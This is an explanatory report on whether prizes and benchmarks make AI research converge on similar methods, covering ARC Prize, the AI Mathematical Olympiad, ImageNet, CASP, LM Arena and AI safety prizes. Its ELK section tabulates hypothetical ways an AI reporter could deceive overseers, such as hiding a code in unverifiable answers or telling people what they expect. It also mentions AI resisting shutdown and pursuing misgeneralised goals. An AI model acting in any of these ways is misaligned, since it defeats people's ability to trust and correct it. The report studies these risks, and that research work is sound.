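ARC Prize found that in 2024, systems with access to the largest language models and about 1,000 times as much computing power scored about as well as contest entries. By December 2025, a commercial model had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that had another model repeatedly check and revise its answers had reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. NVARC's solution cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

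Frontier models running outside the contest's rules have since passed the 85% target. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. According to the winners' press release, four teams also passed 85% in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, and Yi-Chia Chen, working with Simon Frieder and the Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25%.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from contestants' own ideas. Tufa Labs credited its ARC-AGI-3 result largely to better language models and the ability to process images, and found that specially designed tools made its system worse. If better models account for most of the gains, entrants have a strong reason to converge on the best free model, even if they use it in different ways.

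### The AI Mathematical Olympiad

This kind of convergence is clearer in the progress prizes of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. In these Kaggle contests, entrants build freely available systems to solve difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

| | First progress prize (2024) | Second progress prize (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total prize money | about $1.05 million | about $2.1 million |
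| Teams | 1,161 | more than 2,200 |
| Winner | Numina | NVIDIA's NemoSkills |
| Winning score | 29 out of 50 | 34 out of 50, on harder problems |

The number of teams roughly doubled along with the prize money, a much stronger response than in most of the studies discussed earlier. But free models for mathematics improved greatly between the two contests, which made it easier to enter with a reasonable chance of doing well.

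Numina trained an existing model, DeepSeekMath, to write and run short programs as it worked through a problem. Its system made many attempts at each problem and chose the most common answer. DeepSeek, which developed the model, announced that the top four teams had all built on it.

NemoSkills also had its model run programs and make several attempts, but it started from a larger model in Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on solutions written by newer reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The runner-up started from another Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. The leading teams had moved on from the 2024 model, but they still relied heavily on the same sources. A small team can't afford to train a large model from scratch, and only a few good ones are free, so in most cases teams could end up with similar methods without copying each other.

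### What if AI writes the entries?

AI assistants could cause more convergence if entrants let them choose the method as well as write the code. To estimate how many entrants use them, Burtch trained a program to recognise code comments written by language models. The share of Kaggle programs with such comments rose from about 1% before ChatGPT to about 17% by mid-2026. The true share of AI-assisted entries is probably higher, because people often delete or rewrite the comments.

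Contests with more AI-written comments also had more similar code. When the share of AI-written comments was 10 percentage points higher, average distance was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach. Both differences are statistically significant, which qualifies the conclusion that only wording has converged. However, the difference in approach is small, and there was no significant link between AI use and similarity of approach when measured by effective rank. AI may also not be the cause, since some problems may suit both AI assistants and a single standard method.

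Burtch suggests that people still choose the main method themselves and leave routine details to the assistant. Someone might ask for a particular type of neural network without saying how to load the data or which seed to use. The main methods therefore stay varied, while the assistant fills in the rest with its defaults. Case and Danger's work fits this account, since they used Claude models to help with code and research but chose an approach that few other entrants had tried.

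By the same explanation, entrants should converge more if they delegate more to AI agents. A person who only asks an agent to get the highest possible score leaves the choice of method to the agent. Burtch cites research in which different language models gave similar answers to the same open-ended request. If a thousand people gave the same instruction to a few popular agents, they might get many versions of the same few approaches.

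Feedback could counteract this convergence, because an agent that gets a poor score can try something else. Agents may also test unusual ideas that a person would not have time to program. But agents that respond to the same leaderboard in the same way could all switch to similar methods.

A fairly simple experiment could help answer this question. To train the comment detector, Burtch asked four language models to write complete solutions to past Kaggle contests. Researchers could compare the methods in such solutions with those in human entries to the same contests, then let agents revise their work after seeing their scores. If the agents' methods were much more alike after the revisions, a sponsor would have reason to treat a thousand agent-written entries as far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

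## Do benchmark races narrow the methods that AI researchers pursue?

Benchmark races probably make researchers switch faster to whichever method scores best. There is less evidence that they make researchers abandon other methods. In the most direct study, research on older methods stopped growing after one method pulled ahead, but it did not shrink.

### How a score directs research without a purse

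*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset, a measure of success and a public leaderboard. The rewards come from people who use the scores to make other decisions, not from the benchmark itself.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how record scores gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning conferences. Funders used scores too. In the 1980s, DARPA began holding speech recognition competitions that awarded a grant to the developers of the most accurate system. Companies also advertise their scores to customers.

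These rewards can encourage herding more strongly than a single prize does. In the two-approach game, an entrant abandons the favourite approach only if sharing success with others would leave them less than about 29% of the reward. With enough entrants, each share of a single prize falls below that level. But in a benchmark race, ten teams can each publish a small improvement to the same method. If each keeps nearly the full reward, nobody in the game tries the less likely approach, however many take part. Conferences partly offset this when they reward novelty.

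New approaches also take time to catch up. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 90 points and rises by one point a year as people refine the leading method. A new approach starts at 70 and gains 7 points a year. It passes the record in its fourth year, but until then its developer has no record to publish. A researcher with a three-year grant would have good reason to refine the leading method, even though the new approach would soon be better.

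### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, researchers held a yearly ImageNet contest from 2010 to 2017. In the main event, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the label.

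The early winners worked in two stages. People designed formulas that picked out features such as edges and textures, and then a standard method, usually a support vector machine, learned to use those features to tell the categories apart.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides many small filters across the image and adjusts them during training, so it learns the features as well as the categories. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

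Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. The main difference was size, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers in LeCun's network and 60 million in AlexNet. AlexNet's developers could train a network that large on more than a million photographs because they used graphics chips.

Other entrants switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. In the organisers' 2015 account of the contest, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used these networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

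| Year | Winner's error | Winner's approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | hand-designed features and a support vector machine |
| 2011 | 25.8% | hand-designed features and a support vector machine |
| 2012 | 15.3% | convolutional network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | convolutional networks similar to AlexNet |
| 2014 | 6.7% | convolutional network with 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | convolutional network with 152 layers |

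Entrants still tried different designs. The 2014 winner ran filters of several sizes side by side. The 2015 winner added shortcuts that let information skip layers, which made very deep networks much easier to train. Whether these count as different approaches depends on how finely one classifies them, as with the ARC Prize entries.

Hand-designed features almost disappeared from the contest. Koch and Peterson argue that other methods could not benefit as much from graphics chips and large datasets. That may be true, but few people later tested how well the older methods could perform with comparable effort, so later results can't settle the question.

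The rewards for winning were large even though the contest did not offer a big cash prize. In 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million for a small company that the Toronto team had set up. By comparison, the Netflix Prize paid its winners $1 million.

### Protein structures before and after AlphaFold 2

Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting these shapes every two years since 1994. Entrants predict shapes that only the organisers know, as Stolovitzky and colleagues explain.

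For most of CASP's history, entrants used several quite different approaches, often in combination:

- copying the shape of a known protein with a similar sequence
- assembling a chain from short fragments of known structures and searching for the arrangement with the lowest estimated energy
- simulating the physical forces between atoms
- looking for positions in the chain that tend to mutate together in related proteins, because such positions are often in contact

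Teams began converging on neural networks before AlphaFold 2. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold system, which predicted the distances between parts of the protein chain with a residual network, the kind of design that had won ImageNet in 2015. Its median accuracy on the hardest proteins was 58.9 out of 100. The next two teams, which scored 52.5 and 52.4, also used deep learning to estimate which parts of the chain were close together.

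In 2020 DeepMind returned with AlphaFold 2, a substantially new design, and reached a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins. It released the code in July 2021, so other groups could build on the system without reproducing it.

By the 2022 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2 was at the core of all the most successful methods for single proteins, according to a summary by Andriy Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who help run the contest. But they also found that groups varied widely in how they used it and what they combined it with. The standard version with default settings gave the best results for only about two thirds of the proteins. For the rest, groups did better by generating many more candidate structures.

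Researchers still used classical methods on other problems. In 2022, CASP included RNA molecules for the first time, along with predictions of how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. Classical methods did better than deep learning on both.

The pattern was similar for complexes of several proteins in the 2024 round, the latest with published assessments. The assessors report that most groups relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, later versions of the system. The best groups beat the default versions by improving the input data and by generating very many candidates and selecting among them. But on complexes of antibodies with their targets, one group that did not use an AlphaFold system as its main tool did much better than the rest, with a success rate above 60%.

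In CASP, entrants converged most where AlphaFold had a large advantage and kept other methods where it did not. This suggests they switched mainly because the new method was better, although free code made switching much easier. The antibody result shows why a field may benefit if someone keeps working on an alternative.

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein, but Koch and Peterson argue that it has brought biologists no closer to understanding how the protein folds into that shape. CASP rewards accurate predictions of structure, so an approach that explained folding but predicted shapes less accurately would rank lower. Biologists can still study folding outside CASP, but a common score may draw people and money away from questions it doesn't measure.

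### Did benchmarks create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture" after 2012, by which they mean a field organised around one approach and one measure of success.

One study draws on 45 interviews, historical archives and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The study used keyword searches of the papers to estimate how quickly researchers published on each of five approaches. Papers on neural networks surged in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

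*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, cites Koch and Peterson's work as showing that methods such as boosting and support vector machines "rapidly faded away". Koch and Peterson use similar language, but explain that they count constant output as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast.

Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, with 200 on each of five approaches. A few years later they publish 5,000, with 4,200 on neural networks and 200 on each of the others. The share of papers on the other four approaches has fallen from 80% to 16%, even though researchers are doing as much work on them as before. The field has lost little if a few good teams are enough to develop an approach, but a lot if an approach needs a growing community to keep up.

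Older methods may also have declined less in practice than conference papers suggest. XGBoost, which dominated Kaggle contests for several years after AlexNet, is a form of boosting. Much of the data in those contests came in tables, where neural networks had less of an advantage than on images or text.

Benchmarks alone can't explain the narrowing, because AI researchers had used them for 25 years before AlexNet. In DARPA's first speech-recognition competition, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one based on rules written by people. Five more teams entered the following year, and the statistical system won decisively. Researchers then developed several statistical approaches, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, and for two decades no single approach was clearly the most accurate.

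In Koch and Peterson's account, this variety ended when faster chips and larger datasets gave neural networks a lead that grew with further investment. Google, Facebook and other companies had the computers and the data, and enlarging a network was a safer investment than looking for a new idea. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize, told them that researchers would explore new directions once the current approach stopped producing gains, but that "you can always squeeze some extra juice out of scale."

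A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. Because these networks are hard to interpret, researchers have few other ways to judge them and depend even more on benchmarks. This feedback is plausible, but it is unclear from the history how much it contributed to the rise of deep learning. Neural networks might have taken over almost as quickly without leaderboards if people had noticed that they worked better.

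Changes in what researchers report give a more specific reason to think that benchmarks influence which methods they pursue. Early machine-learning papers often included learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from. A reader could see that one method was better with 1,000 examples and another with a million. Koch and Peterson say that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves. When papers report only final accuracy, researchers get no credit for a method that learns well from little data.

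### Fewer datasets and fewer topics

If a whole field uses the same few tests, methods that happen to suit those tests have an advantage across the field. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how concentrated researchers' choices of dataset had become. It analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image classification and machine translation, using data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used.

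They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If x_i is the number of times that papers on a task use dataset i, and there are n datasets with an average of m uses each, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²m)

They multiply this by n/(n − 1) to correct for tasks with few datasets. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if every paper uses the same one.

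By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset received 70 of 100 uses and the others received 10 each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, that is like the leading dataset going from about 62 uses to 70. The increase was smaller for language tasks, and in some versions of the analysis concentration in those tasks did not rise.

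In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for another task, and a few elite institutions had produced the most popular datasets. These institutions therefore influence what much of the field tries to improve.

But researchers can use the same dataset and still use different methods. Every team in the 2012 ImageNet contest used the same photographs, and AlexNet's approach was still very different from those of its main rivals. The study shows that researchers increasingly compete on the same tests, but it doesn't show which methods they use.

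Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at the subjects of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. They used a computer model to sort the papers into topics and calculated several measures of diversity. One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, accounts for how different the topics are:

D = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · p_j · d_ij

Here p_i is the share of research on topic i, and d_ij is the distance between topics i and j. If research is split equally between two topics, the index is 0.1 when the distance between them is 0.2 and 0.4 when the distance is 0.8. A count of topics would be two in both cases.

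Klinger and colleagues find that the diversity of AI research stagnated in the years before 2020, even though the number of papers grew rapidly. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

One concern in the study is that a focus on short-term benefits could lock AI into technologies that turn out worse in the long run, since everyone builds tools and skills for the method already in use. This supports keeping some variety until researchers know more about the alternatives. But the study doesn't measure the effect of benchmarks, and its topics include applications such as health as well as methods. Companies might concentrate on the same topics because those topics are profitable, with or without a leaderboard.

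### When fast adoption is progress

Researchers who kept refining hand-designed features after seeing AlexNet's error rate would have added variety, but many would probably have wasted their time. A count of approaches gives a good alternative and an obsolete one equal weight. Researchers may have switched methods so quickly in 2013 simply because the contest gave them convincing evidence.

A common test can also help an unpopular idea get a fair hearing. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma. He thinks minds began to change only after it produced striking results on a benchmark people already understood, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years. Similarly, in the 1980s, the statistical method that linguists had dismissed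 as "dumb engineering" won DARPA's speech recognition competitions.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they serve the interests of large technology companies, but considers it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress.

These examples show that a benchmark can reward an unpopular idea once it works, but not that a benchmark will support the idea until then. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s, partly because they were difficult to train. From 2004 Hinton led a research programme on them with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which did not require him to win a benchmark first. Producing more ideas like AlexNet may therefore require both grants for unfashionable work and a public test that can show when that work has succeeded.

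Adopting the leader's method also makes sense only if the lead is real. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning research should centre on ideas instead of scores, cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set and that random variation can be larger than a reported improvement. AlexNet's lead of nearly 11 percentage points was hard to dismiss as luck. A lead of 0.2 points may be weak evidence that a method is better, but it can still give researchers a reason to copy it.

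### A game of competing developers

Companies that develop large language models now compete on many capabilities at once. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) ask whether this competition gives the companies' models the same strengths and weaknesses.

In their game, each of N developers divides its investment among several areas. A production function, which can differ from one developer to another, turns that investment into capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Let θ_ik be developer i's level in capability k, w_k the weight the leaderboard gives to that capability, and x_i the developer's total investment. Developer i chooses its investments to maximise

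[1/(N − 1)] · Σ_j Σ_k w_k · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(x_i)

where the sum over j covers its rivals. The function σ turns a difference in capability into a probability of winning a comparison, and c is the cost of the investment. The developer is therefore maximising its average chance of beating a rival, minus what it spends.

Raman and colleagues compare developers' profiles with cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions between capabilities and not on their overall level. A model with levels of 40 in coding and 20 in mathematics has a similarity of 1 to a model with levels of 80 and 40, because each model's coding level is twice its mathematics level. The first model's similarity to a model with levels of 20 in coding and 40 in mathematics is 0.8.

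Developers with the same production function can end up with identical capability profiles. Suppose two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities. Investing x in a capability produces a level of ln(1 + x), and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, both developers invest 1.25 in each capability, and each wins half of all comparisons.

In an example from the paper, each developer is only a quarter as productive in one capability, coding for one and mathematics for the other. Each invests 1 in its stronger capability and nothing in the weaker one, and wins two thirds of comparisons in its own speciality and one third in its rival's. Investing a little in the weaker capability would return 1/36 per unit, half of what it costs. The same leaderboard can therefore produce identical profiles or complete specialisation, depending on what each developer is good at.

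Developers can also reach similar capability profiles by different routes. In another of the paper's examples, one developer invests only in one area and its rival invests only in the other. Their production functions are so different that their capabilities end up in almost the same proportions, with a similarity of 0.99999. Similar profiles are therefore not evidence of similar methods. Two companies could also end up with different profiles by training the same kind of network on different data.

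### Do leading language models have the same strengths?

Raman and colleagues then examine ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They focus on eight categories that were available throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

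The models became much closer in overall performance. From July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of comparisons.

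Part of this narrowing could reflect a longer list of models. If ratings followed a bell curve, going from 100 models to 400 would reduce the expected gap between first and tenth place by about 17%, even if the models were no more alike. That is well short of 53%, so something else probably explains the rest. Weaker developers may have caught up, or voters may find it harder to tell good models apart.

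There is some direct evidence that developers catch up with their rivals. When a developer replaced its best model, it tended to improve most in the categories where it had been furthest behind its best rival. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement. Random error in the ratings could create a similar pattern, because a model rated too low in a category by chance will usually be followed by one that scores higher there, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only a small part of the effect.

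Some developers nevertheless kept distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues subtract each developer's overall strength and each category's average from the ratings, leaving a measure of where a developer does unusually well or badly. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall ratings would suggest. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so the developers' profiles have recently become less specialised.

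The researchers find little evidence that all developers share a common profile, but their method was unlikely to detect one because it subtracts category averages. If every company shifted its effort from creative writing to coding, the averages would shift too, and subtracting them would remove the change from the results. The method can therefore show how developers differ, but not whether they are all moving in the same direction.

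Customers of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, also spread their use across more developers while the top models were becoming closer in quality. The effective number of developers on the service grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that leaderboards caused any of these patterns. Developers also read the same research, hire from one another and train on much of the same public text, so their models might have become more similar without a leaderboard. The study also does not include a group of developers who competed without one.

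It also can't show whether developers are pursuing fewer methods, because it measures only how well their models perform. To find out, researchers would have to compare how each company designs and trains its models, and how much it spends on alternatives it never releases. After 2013, they could see from ImageNet entrants' papers that nearly everyone had switched to convolutional networks. Companies now publish much less about their strongest language models, so outsiders could have trouble detecting a similar change.

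## What have prizes for AI safety attracted?

Prizes for AI safety have usually attracted between ten and two hundred entries each, and much of the money has gone to people who already worked on the subject. The clearest evidence on variety comes from the Alignment Research Center (unrelated to the ARC Prize), which grouped about 90% of the entries to its contest by strategy and found them more alike than it had expected.

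Most of these contests concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An entry may be a philosophical argument or a training method for a kind of system that nobody has built. Organisers cannot rank such work with a hidden test set, so they rely on judges to recognise good ideas, and few people know the problem well enough to do that.

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when a sponsor can easily check a solution, as with a mathematical proof. He doubts that anyone can yet describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. A panel of experts could judge entries instead, but entrants might then write whatever they think the panel will like. If they have all read the same judges' work, that alone may lead them to submit similar entries.

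Judging by a panel may also discourage outsiders. In a 2022 study of very large alignment prizes, Rethink Priorities doubted that researchers from other fields would put much effort into a contest they could win only if five alignment researchers liked their answer.

### The AI Alignment Prize

From November 2017 to December 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran four rounds of a contest for ideas about alignment, with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic.

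| Round | Time allowed | Planned prize money | Entries | Paid | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | $5,000 | over 40 | $15,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 months | $10,000 | 37 | $15,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 months | $10,000 | 12 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.5 months | $10,000 | 10 | $20,000 | 4 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, called the first round a success and tripled the prize money because the entries far exceeded their hopes. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) also paid more than planned in the second round. Entries then fell by two thirds in the third round. They thought people might need more time, so they more than doubled the length of the fourth round, but it drew only ten entries.

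In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest because participation kept falling. One reader objected that this was too soon, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the decline should have stopped by itself. The free-entry model supports this argument. The money paid per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, which should have drawn entrants back.

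One of the organisers replied that the prize offered too little money and too little prestige. He thought that people seldom work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous, and that a prize ten times as large would mostly have attracted bad entries. He also thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty.

The first round may also have used up a backlog of old drafts, leaving later rounds to rely on newer ideas. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking the goal it stands for. He said that about 20% of the piece had sat in his drafts folder for months, and that he would probably never have finished it without the prize.

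Another reader suggested that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and given up because the winning entries looked better than anything they could produce. This reader had felt the same way in the second round. Translators on Taskcn reacted similarly to a strong early entry.

The winning entries covered very different topics. In the first round alone, these included ways to deflect threats against an AI system, mathematical guarantees for systems that learn goals from one another, and the kinds of decision-making that different training environments produce. But the contest asked for ideas about a whole field, so this variety doesn't show how much entrants' approaches would differ if they were all working on one problem.

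### 197 proposals for one problem

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on a single problem, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows.

The Center illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. One part of an AI system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The camera image looks normal, but the predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it had to model the theft to forecast the image.

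A second part of the system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they know the right answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- a direct translator, which reports the information inside the predictor
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe

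They give different answers only when people are wrong, and people can't knowingly include such cases in the training data. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator.

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set an unusually precise rule for a judged contest: a proposal won if it could handle every counterexample the Center had already published. A counterexample is an imaginary but possible case in which the proposed training would still produce the wrong reporter. The judges therefore had to think of a new counterexample to defeat a winning proposal. The Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal. It said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

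The Alignment Research Center's contest received 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Several proposals contained ideas new to the organisers, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The organisers wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals."

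Their results post describes nine main strategies and gives at least one counterexample to each:

| Strategy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter picks at random among the possibilities that fit the camera image |
| Penalise a reporter that would help to predict people's beliefs | Training produces a human simulator too scrambled for other programs to use |
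| Reward answers that help another AI system | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check, such as what is on the far side of the Moon |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | The predictor's own description can change abruptly, for example if it adds the word "not" to a sentence |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter uses | Working out what people will believe may take less information than working out the truth |
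| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient compression may itself involve simulating a person |
| Alter one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and gives the answers a person would expect |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may switch to a completely different way of modelling the world |
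| Have the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor may get more useful work from that model by describing a made-up situation |

Proposals based on the first two strategies received only honourable mentions, because the Center had already published counterexamples to them. The post also covers seven smaller groups of proposals, such as those that add more sensors or use AI assistants to help people check answers. If the 16 groups contain about 90% of the proposals, they average about 11 each.

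This grouping is useful to a sponsor because it puts together proposals that fail for the same reason. If one counterexample defeats 11 proposals, the sponsor has learned little more from them than from one or two. However, the post doesn't give the size of each group, and it includes little about the remaining 20 or so proposals, which may include the most unusual ones.

The proposals were so similar because entrants all started from the same long report, which explained the problem, gave examples of possible strategies and showed how each could fail. Someone who reads that a strategy has one flaw will naturally try to repair that flaw. Entrants probably did not copy one another much, because the Center planned to release summaries only after the deadline. The official template for the ARC-AGI-3 contest also made entries more alike.

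The payment rule also gave entrants no reason to avoid a popular strategy. Unlike in the two-approach game, a proposal that met the standard could win the same amount no matter how many similar proposals met it. This encouraged people to enter, but a sponsor who wanted more variety could have reduced the prize for each additional proposal with the same basic idea.

That would have required the judges to decide which proposals were the same, which was difficult even for experts. One entrant argued in the comments that the organisers had put his proposal in the wrong group and that the counterexample for that group did not defeat it. After a long technical exchange, an organiser agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than the others he had in mind. He thought a different counterexample would probably defeat it but had not yet written it out formally. The Center acknowledged making "many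 fuzzy judgment calls" and warned that proposals that won no prize were not necessarily worse than those that did.

### What happens when no entry is good enough?

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, and the exceptions may reveal harmful behaviour that training encourages. Anyone could run a proposed task on models of different sizes, but judges had to decide whether the task was important and new.

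NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* advertised a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the first round drew 43 submissions, four of which won third prizes. Seven more won third prizes in the second round.

The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, but no second prizes and no grand prize. In their final results, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, they explain that they found no problem robust and important enough in the long term to deserve the grand prize. At the advertised rate, the third prizes cost $55,000, so the organisers kept nearly four fifths of the $250,000. They may have been right, but an entrant who expected such strict judging would have treated the prize pool as much smaller.

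*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's paper, reports 99 submissions over the two rounds, while the results post reports over 80 unique ones. The organisers invited winners to be co-authors, which may have mattered as much to some researchers as $5,000. The paper identifies four likely causes of inverse scaling across the 11 winning tasks and examples from other research. One is that models repeat memorised text instead of following a new instruction. The tasks therefore varied more on the surface than in what they revealed about models.

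Some of the discoveries did not hold for later models. In one winning task, "hindsight neglect", a model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds at the time. Larger models did worse because they were more easily misled by whether the bet had paid off. Commenters on *Inverse Scaling Prize* point out that GPT-4, released in 2023, reversed this trend. Judges could test tasks only on existing models, so they could easily mistake a temporary weakness for a lasting one.

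### Contests judged on arguments

AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems and let anyone enter. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far end may learn to run to the end instead of collecting the coin. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design an advanced AI system that won't resist being turned off.

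The AI Alignment Awards contests received 118 submissions. They gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000, so about one entry in ten won money. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant.

One critic pointed out that the panel had no senior machine-learning researcher, and said this would suggest to people outside the alignment community that no such researcher took the problems seriously. If so, the choice of judges may have affected who entered, however large the prizes were. The organisers said they had not designed the contests mainly for established researchers, and that neither problem was defined well enough for precise grading.

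Open Philanthropy held the AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its opinions about advanced AI. In 2023 it awarded two first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500. One first-prize essay used evidence from financial markets to argue that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other rejected an argument that compares AI development with human evolution. A second-prize essay estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe from the frequency of events in comparable categories.

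These essays used very different methods but tended to reach similar conclusions. An organiser wrote in the comments on the results that Open Philanthropy had looked for the best challenges to its views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges. Selecting for such challenges made the winning essays' conclusions more alike, however varied the full set of entries was.

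The same organiser said that the essays had not changed the judges' views much, and that other employees might have chosen different winners. This is a weak result for a contest meant to inform its sponsor, though judges still learn something if they read the best available objections and remain unconvinced.

### Benchmarks and software

Some sponsors have tried to pay for safety work that is easier to assess. SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new tests that measure risks from AI. It was open from March 2024 to February 2025 and covered four areas, including robustness and monitoring. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each.

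The contest's judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how useful progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the results. These criteria are more practical than judging whether an argument about future AI systems is correct. Many machine-learning researchers already produce benchmarks, so entrants did not have to learn an unfamiliar theory first.

DARPA ran a much larger contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SoK* as the largest competition so far for such systems. About 40 teams competed in the semifinal, and each of the seven finalists received $2 million before the final. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

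DARPA could score the teams' systems because it put known flaws into real open-source programs and checked whether the systems found and fixed them. A repair works if it fixes the flaw without breaking the program, whatever an expert thinks of the idea behind it. But the contest was about using AI to protect other software, so DARPA did not have to specify what makes an AI system itself safe.

The finalists used similar methods in different proportions. They all used large language models, and most also used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it crash. Trail of Bits, which finished second, used language models largely to make fuzzing more effective and to write repairs. Theori, which finished third, relied much more on language models to find flaws by reading the code. Team Atlanta ran several bug-finding methods at once, so its entry had some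 of the variety that a sponsor might otherwise need separate teams to get.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on Team Atlanta's system, compares the contest with DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which teams used fuzzing and mathematical analysis on simplified programs. DARPA strongly encouraged the use of language models in the later contest by making them its theme and giving teams access to them. It also required finalists to publish their systems, so teams in a future contest would probably start from that code.

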